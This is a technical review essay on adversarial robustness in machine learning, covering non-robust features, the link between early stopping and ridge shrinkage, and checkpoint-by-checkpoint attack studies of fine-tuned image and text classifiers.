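They tested the idea with two experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the first, they used a model that adversarial training had made robust. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the robust model's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for both. This kept the patterns that the robust model uses and made the others uninformative. A new model trained on these images without attacks was fairly robust on normal test images. When they built the images with a model that had not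 been adversarially trained, the new model was accurate but had almost no robustness.

In the second experiment, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary model mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. Yet a model trained on it classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In another version, the new label depended on the old one (all dogs were labelled as cats, for instance), so everything a person can see in the image pointed to a wrong answer. The model still got 43.7% right. It could only have learnt to do this from the small alterations, so the patterns in them must also help to classify ordinary images.

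Some of the 63.3% may come from traces of robust features in the alterations, though Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate that this effect is small. They also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes one from a study in which a network learned to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million test points, but most axes of its ellipsoidal boundary were in the wrong place, so it still misclassified some points on the spheres. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

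The word "contrived" in the film review, which TextFooler replaced with "engineered", is a likely counterpart in text. The model's reliance on it isn't necessarily a mistake, since "contrived" does predict a negative review.

The case for early stopping depends on a link between such features and training time. Tsipras and colleagues found something close to this link in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. A classifier restricted to features that correlated well with the label was robust without adversarial training. As they allowed it to use more weakly correlated features, its accuracy rose and its robustness fell. If gradient descent started using features in the same order, stopping it early would preserve robustness.

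### Data that allow both

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict is not inherent in most image tasks. If any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to attacks that move an input by less than $r$. It assigns each input to the nearest class, measuring the distance to the closest possible member of that class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. After an attack, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier gives the same answer.

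They then measured the gaps between classes in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), while attacks in the literature usually change pixels by at most 0.031. The gaps in the other three datasets were also well above the usual attack size, apart from a few duplicated or noisy images. Tsipras and colleagues' invented task has no such gap, because its normal distributions overlap and the attacker can move a typical input into the other class.

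The argument assumes that the classes are separate, which is doubtful for lane changes. Two nearly identical traffic scenes can end differently because one driver decides to pull out and the other doesn't. A 10% change to a neighbour's speed may turn one scene into the other, and no classifier can label both correctly. The assumption is more plausible for synonym attacks, since the attacker is supposed to preserve the meaning and a reader would give both versions the same label. Yang and colleagues warn that the manoeuvres of self-driving cars involve a much broader kind of robustness than researchers have studied.

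Even where a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Building the one in the proof requires knowing every possible member of each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that training can fail in this way, using a family of tasks in which the label is determined both by a complicated rule over robust features and by the sign of one fragile coordinate. Each task has a classifier with 100% accuracy under attack, and a simple method finds one with 100% clean accuracy. But every learning method averages less than 51% accuracy under attack across the family, because the complicated rule can't be inferred from a limited sample.

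Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, also blame limited data, but they explain a different loss, the drop in clean accuracy that training on altered inputs can cause. They assume a linear task without noise in which the true weights are perfectly accurate and robust. Their smallest example has three weights. Suppose the true values of the first two are 1 and 0. One training example fixes the third weight and leaves the first two free, so the solution with the smallest norm sets both to zero, which is wrong by 1 on the first weight and correct on the second. If a correct extra example reveals only the sum of the first two weights, the smallest-norm solution sets each to 0.5 and is wrong by 0.5 on both. When the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the extra example raises the expected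 squared error from 1 to $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$.

With enough data to determine all the weights, this loss disappears. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy less as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found that it improved accuracy with few images and reduced it with many. Both findings can hold, because the loss may first grow and then shrink as data is added, as another 2020 proof showed for small attacks. Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that unlabelled data can remove the loss in the linear case. These results all concern accuracy lost through adversarial training, not ordinary fine-tuning.

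### Early stopping as shrinkage

For linear models, the effect of stopping has an exact formula. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, studied gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error over $n$ examples. The weights $\beta$ start at zero and follow

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{1}{n} X^\top (y - X\beta),$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ now stands for the list of their targets. The matrix $X^\top X/n$ splits the feature space into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue $L$ that measures how much the inputs vary along it. Write $b$ for the model's weight along one direction and $\hat b$ for the weight at the end of training. Each direction then evolves on its own:

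$$\frac{db}{dt} = L(\hat b - b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b(t) = \left(1 - e^{-Lt}\right)\hat b.$$

Training learns the weights quickly in directions with a large eigenvalue, where the data vary most, and much more slowly in the others. Stopping early therefore keeps the weights closer to zero than further training would, especially in the directions where the data vary least.

Ridge regression has nearly the same effect as early stopping. It adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$ to the mean squared error and trains to convergence, which shrinks each weight to the fraction $L/(L+\lambda)$ of its unpenalized value. Stopping at time $t$ roughly matches ridge regression with $\lambda = 1/t$.

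| Eigenvalue | Learnt by $t = 5$ | Ridge, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Learnt by $t = 500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 39.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 99.3% |

Ali and colleagues proved that, with this matching, the stopped model's expected error in estimating the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. When both methods use their best setting and the error is averaged over possible true weights, the ratio is at most 1.22.

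The usual argument for stopping early is that it reduces the error from noisy labels. By the end of training, label noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds an error of $\sigma^2/(nL)$ along a direction with eigenvalue $L$, which is 100 times larger for an eigenvalue of 0.01 than for 1. Stopping at $t = 5$ cuts this error from $100\,\sigma^2/n$ to about $0.24\,\sigma^2/n$ along the direction with the smaller eigenvalue, but the model then learns hardly any of the true signal there. Stopping therefore improves clean accuracy when that signal is weak.

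### Which directions are fragile

Suppose an attacker can move an input by 0.1 in any direction. Inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along the direction with eigenvalue 1, and of 0.1 along the direction with eigenvalue 0.01, so the attack is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first direction and a full standard deviation in the second. For the second direction to affect the output as much as the first, the model also needs a weight ten times as large, and the attack's effect grows with the weight. Gradient descent learns these low-eigenvalue directions late, so stopping early limits the weights that make the model most vulnerable to this attacker.

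Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, proved this for unlimited data. If the attacker has the same budget in every direction, stopping at the right time gives an error under attack at most 1.69 times that of the best possible linear model, while training to the end can be arbitrarily worse. Stopping early doesn't help against weak attacks. By their formula, if two features both have variance 1, the fully trained model is optimal against any shift of up to 0.8. If the second feature has variance 0.01 and the true weights are equal, that limit falls to 0.11.

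The guarantee fails when the attacker's budget differs between features. In one of their examples, with numbers added here, the target is $0.1x_1 + x_2$, both features have variance 1, and the attacker can move $x_1$ by up to 5 but $x_2$ by only 0.05. Gradient descent learns both features at the same speed, so every model stopped early is a scaled-down copy of the fully trained model. The fully trained model has the lowest mean squared error under attack of any of these, at 0.25. A model that ignored $x_1$ would have an error of only 0.02, but gradient descent doesn't produce that model at any stopping point.

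Wang and Liu's attacker has this kind of lopsided budget, because it can alter only the data about neighbouring cars. So the theorem gives no reason to expect that the lane-change model learnt the attackable features last.

Scetbon and Dohmatob fixed the method by giving each feature its own learning rate, chosen to suit the attack. This restores the factor of 1.69 for attacks like the one in the example. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which also adjusts the step for each weight. But Adam bases the steps on past gradients, not on the attack, so it changes the order in which the model learns features without any particular tendency to leave the fragile ones until last.

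Gradient descent on an extremely wide network behaves like regression with a fixed kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs). The formula $1 - e^{-Lt}$ therefore applies again, with the kernel's eigenvalues as $L$, and the network learns features with larger eigenvalues sooner. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, examined such kernels on pictures of cars and planes. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and many useful but non-robust ones came later, though some came early. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) contains a proof that the top features are more robust. These results are the best theoretical support for stopping early, but they describe networks that start from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained ones.

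### Where training starts

Fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights. If $b_0$ is the starting weight along a direction, the formula becomes

$$b(t) = \hat b + e^{-Lt}\,(b_0 - \hat b),$$

so stopping early shrinks the model towards what it was before fine-tuning. That is good for robustness only if the pre-trained weights were robust for the new task. Suppose the pre-trained model has a weight of 2 on a fragile direction with eigenvalue 0.01, and the task calls for 0.5. At $t = 5$ the weight is still 1.93, and more training would make the model safer.

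The example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones shows how much the starting weights matter. The table gives exact results for gradient descent on the squared error with unlimited data, from two starting points. One model starts with a weight of 1 on the strong feature and 0 on the others, as if pre-training had taught it the robust pattern. The other starts with all weights at 0. Both are tested with shifts of up to 0.6 in every feature.

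| Time | Strong-feature start, clean | Strong-feature start, attacked | Zero start, clean | Zero start, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | none | none |
| 1 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 17.9% | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 4.5% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 0.7% |
| End | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.8% |

When the weights start at zero, no stopping time works well. The 100 weak features vary together because they all follow the label, so their average has the largest eigenvalue and gradient descent learns this fragile pattern first. Training longer helps very slightly.

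When the model starts from the strong feature, stopping early preserves nearly all the robustness, but robustness falls before clean accuracy has levelled off. By time 3, the model has lost most of its accuracy under attack and gained only a tenth of a point on clean data, and the main gains in clean accuracy come later. A developer who stopped at time 1 would keep a model that had learnt almost nothing from fine-tuning. Stopping early also limits the developer to the models that training produces along the way. The one at time 5 has 4.5% accuracy under attack, far below the 59% that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues allows at 96.9% clean accuracy.

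Real fine-tuning is somewhere between these cases. A new classification head starts from random weights, while the layers below it start from pre-trained weights. The update that LoRA adds to a weight matrix starts at zero, so stopping early keeps the whole matrix near its pre-trained value. The linear formulas don't describe these models exactly, because the gradient on one layer depends on the weights of the others.

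### Fitting the training data exactly

A separate argument for stopping concerns models that fit every training example perfectly, as large networks often do. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that a perfect fit can reduce robustness even when the labels contain no errors. Their proof covers linear regression with more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. With twice as many features as examples, this solution is the sum of half the true weight vector and an error at right angles to it that is half as long as the true vector.

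Their attacker may move an input only in directions that leave the true answer unchanged, so the attack works through the sideways error alone. Write $P$ for the error along the true weights, $O$ for the sideways error and $\epsilon$ for the size of the attack. The expected squared error under attack is

$$P^2 + (1+\epsilon^2)\,O^2 + \epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}}\; O\sqrt{P^2 + O^2}.$$

Both errors count equally without an attack, and the exact fit is best. An attack makes $O$ count for more, and a ridge penalty reduces $O$ faster than it increases $P$, so some penalty helps.

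The benefit is modest in the cases that are easy to calculate. For an attack of size 0.4 and twice as many features as examples, the formula gives an error under attack of 0.77 for the exact fit and 0.75 for the best penalty. The penalty also raises the clean error from 0.50 to 0.52. With eight times as many features as examples, the exact fit has an error of 1.09, which is worse than always predicting zero (1.00). But the best penalty then shrinks the weights to almost nothing, so the gain comes mostly from predicting values close to zero.

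The theorem covers ridge regularization, not early stopping. Donhauser and colleagues found similar benefits from early stopping in simulations and in small networks trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s, after removing doubtful images from the data. They left a formal proof for early stopping to later work. The general equivalence between stopping and ridge can't replace that proof, because it only covers errors without an attack and its factor of 1.22 is too loose to establish a gain of 3%.

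When the labels do contain noise, the case against an exact fit is stronger. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a limit on the robustness of any method that fits noisy training data almost exactly, with any kind of model. Such a method has to reproduce the random error in each training label. This can be harmless on clean inputs, because the model can confine each error to a tiny neighbourhood of the training point, where new inputs rarely fall. But an attacker can move an input into whichever neighbourhood within reach has the largest error. With ten training points in reach, the largest label error is typically about 1.8 standard deviations, and with a thousand it is about 3.4. More data therefore make an exactly fitted model less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

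If a method leaves errors of at least moderate size on the training data, the extra damage disappears and the method again achieves the best possible rate. This supports stopping before the training loss reaches zero, but not while the model is still far from fitting its data. The result may not apply to the lane-change model, which had little chance to memorise labels if it was trained on each sample at most once, as one reading of its settings implies. The proof also assumes numerical inputs spread fairly evenly over a space of fixed dimension, which does not describe prompts made of words.

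### A toy model of fine-tuning

Little theory deals with fine-tuning itself. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026), an empirical study, still lists the robustness of fine-tuned models as an open challenge. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, made a direct attempt by extending the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Their pre-trained classifier gives each of the $d$ weak features a weight of $1/d$. Fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of them. They calculate that 99% accuracy then requires

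$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}},$$

and conclude that full fine-tuning, with $k = d$, lets the model get by with weaker features and so makes it more vulnerable.

This can't be right for full fine-tuning. If every weight goes from $1/d$ to $2/d$, every score doubles and no sign changes, so the fine-tuned classifier gives exactly the same answers as the pre-trained one. The slip is in the variance. Doubling the weight on a feature multiplies its contribution to the variance by four, but Li and colleagues multiply it by two, as if the second copy were a fresh, independent measurement. With the right variance, the condition is

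$$\eta \ge 2.33\,\frac{\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}.$$

This gives the same $2.33/\sqrt{d}$ for $k = 0$ and $k = d$. For values of $k$ in between, the requirement is stricter by at most 6%, reached when fine-tuning changes a third of the weights. With 100 weak features, their bound for full fine-tuning allows $\eta = 0.165$, but the classifier's actual accuracy at that value is about 95%.

We couldn't learn much about robustness from a corrected formula either. $\eta$ is a property of the data, so no fine-tuning method can change it. The derivation also assumes the update instead of obtaining it from training. It gives the strong feature zero weight both before and after the update, so the model has no robust pattern to lose. The paper's experiments, which track image models step by step through fine-tuning, don't depend on the derivation.

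## Experiments that follow robustness through ordinary fine-tuning

Finding out whether fine-tuning picks up fragile patterns late takes an experiment, and the most direct one is to save many checkpoints from one training run and attack each of them. Li and colleagues, who proposed the toy model of fine-tuning, also ran the most thorough experiment of this kind, using only image classifiers. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent for language models, so most of the evidence on text comes from studies that measured something slightly different.

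### Image classifiers under attack every 50 steps

Li and colleagues started from ViT-Base, a transformer trained to sort 14 million pictures into 21,843 classes. They fine-tuned it with seven methods on five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object), CUB-200 (200 species of bird) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). Including a sixth dataset for distribution shift (differences between training and test data that no attacker designed), they produced 231 models and about 2,100 measurements of accuracy under attack.

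The attack was PGD, applied to pixels instead of word embeddings. It could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, one level on the usual brightness scale, and it took 15 steps, each a quarter of that size. The attack ran every 50 training steps up to step 700, then every 1,000 steps up to step 3,000, and every 6,000 steps after that. Robustness peaked within the first three epochs, so checking once per epoch would have missed much of what was found.

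On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell steadily to about 10% by the end of training. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and two other methods all showed this pattern, although the decline was slightly slower for LoRA. The initial rise is expected because the model starts with an untrained classification head and gets almost nothing right at step 0, with or without an attack.

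How much clean accuracy a model loses by stopping at peak robustness depends on the task. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, accuracy under attack was highest when clean accuracy was still roughly 10 points below its final level. Stopping there on Caltech-256 would give a model with about 80% clean accuracy and 25% accuracy under attack, instead of 90% and 10% at the end of fine-tuning. The attack success rate also rises from about 69% at the peak to 89% at the end, so the later model's higher clean accuracy doesn't explain the drop in robustness.

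If attackers alter a share $q$ of all inputs, the earlier checkpoint gets more answers right overall when

$$15q > 10(1-q), \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > 40\%.$$

If F1 stands in for accuracy, Wang and Liu's two lane-change models also break even when two in five inputs are attacked, because the earlier model scores 2 points lower than the later one without an attack and 3 points higher under attack. Few systems are attacked that often, so stopping early makes sense mainly where an error under attack does much more harm than an ordinary one.

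On CIFAR-10 the trade-off was milder, and accuracy under attack stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy rose by its last 2 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the pre-training data, which also contains all ten classes, whereas telling 200 kinds of bird apart requires fine details that an attacker can easily disturb. That is plausible, but the five datasets also differ in size, resolution and number of classes. On Places365, a set of about 1.8 million photographs of places, clean accuracy only reached about 50% and accuracy under attack stayed below about 5%, which is too low to show a trend.

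The attack was also mild by the standards of image research, which often allows changes about eight times as large. An undefended model would probably fail on nearly every image at every checkpoint under those larger changes, so robustness would have no peak at which to stop fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning methods compared by their frontiers

To compare the seven methods, Li and colleagues plotted each checkpoint by its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack. They kept the Pareto frontier, extended its two ends to the axes and measured the area it encloses. Take a frontier with only two checkpoints, one with 80% clean accuracy and 25% under attack, and the other with 90% and 10%. If a straight line joins them, the area is

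$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85 \approx 0.22.$$

These are the areas they reported, all for image models:

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | Bias terms (constants added in each layer) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | Small extra layers in compressed form | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
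| LoRA | Thin matrices beside the attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | Small extra layers | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| (IA)³ | Factors that rescale internal values | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | The classification head only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit has the largest area on the two CIFAR sets, 81.5% and 75% above the average of the seven methods. Compacter leads on the other three, by 24% on Caltech-256, 34.6% on CUB-200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs. (The paper's text swaps some of these percentages, but these match the areas in its table.) Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter complex ones.

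The table supports choosing BitFit when the task is unknown. BitFit's area is within 0.01 of Compacter's on all three of the harder datasets, while Compacter's area on CIFAR-10 is less than half of BitFit's. The areas have no error bars, and a gap of 0.01 could easily be noise.

The area also depends mostly on peak robustness, because clean accuracy changes little along a frontier like the one in the example, while accuracy under attack more than doubles. So one good early checkpoint can give a method a large area, even if its final model is fragile. Li and colleagues note that simpler methods such as BitFit reach higher peaks but then lose robustness faster. A developer who chose BitFit for its area and then trained to the end would miss most of the benefit.

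Linear probing leaves the pre-trained layers unchanged, but it has the smallest area on three of the five datasets and a below-average area on the other two. Its low clean accuracy explains part of this. Still, staying close to the pre-trained weights evidently doesn't guarantee robustness on the new task, which complicates the idea that stopping early works by keeping a model close to those weights.

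For distribution shift, they used DomainNet, which has about 587,000 images in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches. They fine-tuned a model on one style and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose with clean accuracy and levelled off at a lower value. Both fell slightly after training had converged, which looks like ordinary overfitting. Full fine-tuning did best on the unfamiliar styles, at about 73%, although its areas under attack were below average on every dataset. Linear probing did worst, at about 61%. Stopping when robustness to attacks peaked would have made these models less accurate on unfamiliar styles, if the two curves follow the same course on both kinds of data.

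### Text classifiers before and after fine-tuning

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fine-tuned a BERT-type or Llama-type classifier in the ordinary way and attacked it at a series of checkpoints. The closest is Wang and Liu's study, which uses two stopping points.

*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten pairs of models from Hugging Face, each consisting of an original and a version that someone had fine-tuned further. It tested both models in each pair with six attacks on four datasets. In the eight pairs with a BERT architecture, the attack success rate rose after fine-tuning by an average of 16.84 percentage points, and in one pair by more than 35. It fell in the other two pairs, which use Electra, a model that learns in pre-training to spot words that another model has replaced. Synonym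 attacks also replace words, so this pre-training may have given Electra something useful that fine-tuning then brought out, but two pairs are too few to be sure.

The same study measured how often adversarial examples that had worked against an original model also worked against its fine-tuned version. The rate was 78.57%, compared with 58.24% for a standard dataset. Reusing old examples to test a later version therefore works fairly well, but it misses some of the damage a fresh attack would do.

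For Llama 2, the model family used for the lane-change predictor, *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a task often made models more sensitive to attacks. Like Wang and Liu, it found larger drops in accuracy for 13-billion-parameter models than for 7-billion ones, but here too a larger drop may not mean lower accuracy under attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), a study of classifiers that detect bias, attacked only the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

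Comparisons of this kind can't reveal a peak between the two measurements, and they can even mislead readers about the direction of the change. On Caltech-256, the image models' accuracy under attack rose from almost nothing to 25% and then fell to 10%, so someone who looked only at the start and the end would have concluded that fine-tuning made them more robust.

A few studies attacked text models at several points in training, but they used adversarial training. *ProTransformer* (2024) added 1,000 altered examples to the training data before each epoch and attacked BERT at six checkpoints on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Accuracy under TextFooler, a synonym attack, rose from 19.7% to 40.1%, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.2% and 94.6%. Under PWWS, another synonym attack, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.6%, then fell to 59.3% in the last epoch. *Improving robustness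 of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022) also found that robustness improved slowly with more epochs of adversarial training. These results don't show what happens when the training data contain no attacks. Running four attacks on six checkpoints of BERT was evidently feasible, so the same set-up could be used to test this by leaving out the altered examples.

### Rare examples that take longer to learn

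Text experiments show that longer fine-tuning clearly improves one kind of robustness. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT for 20 epochs and tested it after each one. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence implies another. When two sentences in the training data share most of their words, the answer is usually yes, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. A separate test set, HANS, contains pairs for which this shortcut fails, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". McCoy and colleagues tested their 100 copies of BERT on the same set.

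BERT's accuracy on ordinary held-out data levelled off at about the third epoch, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. With long fine-tuning, BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, averaged over five seeds, compared with 53.8% in earlier work that trained it for less time. The corresponding scores on ordinary data were 84.5% and 84.0%, so the improvement was almost invisible in clean accuracy.

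Rare training examples account for the gain. Only 727 of the 393,000 training pairs, about 0.2%, have a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first but a correct answer other than yes. Training minimises the average loss, so examples this rare have little influence on each update while the model is still improving on the rest. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. When Tu and colleagues removed enough of them, most models fell to nearly chance level on HANS, while removing the same number of random pairs made little difference.

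More epochs don't help much if the training data contain too few such examples or if the pattern is too subtle. In the second task, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The difficult pairs use the same words in a different order, and the training set has only 247 similar pairs. Long fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy on the difficult pairs from 33.5% to 36.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

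These results count against the usual practice of stopping fine-tuning when validation loss begins to rise. Tu and colleagues saw this loss rise while validation accuracy stayed almost the same, so a developer who stopped at that point would have missed part of the improvement on HANS. They warn that ordinary held-out data are not enough for choosing a stopping point.

HANS, however, uses the same sentences for every model, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the wording most likely to mislead a particular checkpoint. A model could get better at HANS and worse at withstanding synonym attacks in the same epoch. Tu and colleagues did not run such attacks, though it would be easy to measure both on the same checkpoints.

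### Robustness that appears late

Robustness to attacks can also improve with more training, at least in networks that start from random weights. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) kept training networks long after their accuracy had levelled off and attacked them with PGD throughout. A ResNet-18 image classifier began to withstand attacks on CIFAR-10 images after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images. They call this late improvement delayed robustness, and they also found it in several other image networks and in a small GPT-type model that predicts the next character of Shakespeare's text. They attacked the GPT-type model through its embeddings.

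Their explanation concerns the shape of the function that a network computes. A network made of simple on-off units divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a single linear formula in each. If many boundaries between regions pass close to an input, a small shift can cross several of them and change the output abruptly. To estimate how many there are, Humayun and colleagues did the following:

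1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to each other, and mark two points along each, a tiny distance to either side of the input.
2. Run all these points through the network.
3. In each layer, count the units that are on for some of the points and off for others, and add up the counts.

The total usually fell at first, rose while the network was fitting its training data, and then fell again. Robustness appeared during the second fall, when the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered near the border between classes. More training data made this happen earlier, while training on random labels delayed it. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales the values in each layer, prevented or greatly delayed it.

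The apparent robustness may mean only that PGD had stopped working. PGD follows gradients, so a fragile model can look robust if its gradients become tiny or misleading. A November 2026 follow-up, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this concern. It used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, and still found delayed robustness in image networks and in a small GPT.

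They also propose a cause. Some networks develop a handful of internal values that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, known as massive activations. The distance from a layer's input $x$ to the boundary of a unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$ is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0$, the point $(1, -0.5)$ is only 0.2 from the boundary. If the first value grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.6, and a small shift of the input can no longer switch the unit. To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest values in the small GPT to zero. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random values lowered it only to 57.3%. But removing the large values also cut clean accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, so some of the lost stability may come from general damage to the model.

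The same paper has the closest thing to a checkpoint-by-checkpoint attack study on a large language model. Fahradyan and colleagues attacked saved states of Pythia, a family of models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pre-training. Robustness to small shifts of the embeddings grew together with the massive activations. This happened relatively earlier than in the small networks, which the researchers suspect is because Pythia's training set is much larger. If so, pre-trained language models have probably been through much of this change before anyone fine-tunes them. The robustness they gained is slight. In one test of the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, only 6.6% of next-word predictions stayed the same under attack. These experiments cover only pre-training, so they don't show whether fine-tuning later adds to that robustness or reduces it.

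### Robustness relative to accuracy

An older result on image models seems to support stopping early. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured robustness to distribution shift at every epoch and found that it peaked midway and then disappeared. But their measure, effective robustness, is a relative one. It compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy one would expect from its score on ordinary data:

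$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to many finished models. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a second test set that other researchers collected by the same procedure, the fit is

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(a) = 0.8318\,\operatorname{logit}(a) - 0.4736, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The table applies this formula to two checkpoints with invented accuracies.

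| | CIFAR-10 | Expected on CIFAR-10.1 | Actual on CIFAR-10.1 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 90% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 3.0 points |
| Later checkpoint | 95% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 0 |

The later checkpoint has lost all its effective robustness, but its accuracy on the shifted images is 5.3 points higher. Andreassen and colleagues found the same pattern in real training runs: accuracy on ordinary and shifted images rose together while effective robustness declined. Anyone choosing a checkpoint to use on shifted images would have kept training. This agrees with the DomainNet results, in which accuracy on unfamiliar styles rose and then levelled off.

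Andreassen and colleagues found that networks trained from random weights never had much effective robustness, and that larger and more varied pre-training data produced a higher peak in effective robustness during fine-tuning. At its peak, the best model correctly classified about 10% of the images that every model in a large comparison group had got wrong. They suspected that forgetting caused the later decline, so they mixed pre-training images into the fine-tuning data. In one model, ordinary fine-tuning had cut accuracy on the original task from 69% to 39%. The mixture kept it at 63% but did not improve effective robustness.

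Fine-tuning can lower a model's accuracy on shifted data if the model could already do the task. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) started with models that had learned to reconstruct medical scans from varied data, and fine-tuned each one on a single new dataset. Each model improved on that dataset and got worse on all the others. An image classifier with a new head can't lose accuracy in this way, because it can't do the task before fine-tuning. The lane-change predictor is closer to the classifier, since Llama 2 was poor at predicting lane changes before fine-tuning.

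More recent work on images suggests stopping training early in only part of a network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, trained networks and tested them on images with noise, blur and similar faults. The first few layers gave the most consistent output on such images early in training, then became more sensitive to the faults. Freezing those layers early while the rest kept training raised accuracy on the faulty images from 39.2% to 42.5%, and restoring them to an earlier state partway through training raised it to 43.1%. In a smaller network, either change lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.4 points. These faults are not attacks, and the networks were not pre-trained, but the approach avoids the main drawback that Li and colleagues found, because most of the network keeps learning the task.

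### Why longer training helps in some experiments and hurts in others

These results are compatible, partly because the tests measure different abilities. HANS tests whether BERT has learned an exception that is rare in its training data, while PGD tests whether an image model keeps its answer when an attacker searches for the most damaging change allowed. Extra epochs give a model more chances to learn the exception, but they also let it rely more on fragile details.

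The starting weights matter too. In the worked example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, only the model that started from the strong feature had much robustness to lose. The pre-trained image models in Li and colleagues' experiments resemble that model, while the networks that Humayun and colleagues trained from random weights are closer to the one that started from zero. Electra improved after fine-tuning, so the kind of pre-training may also matter.

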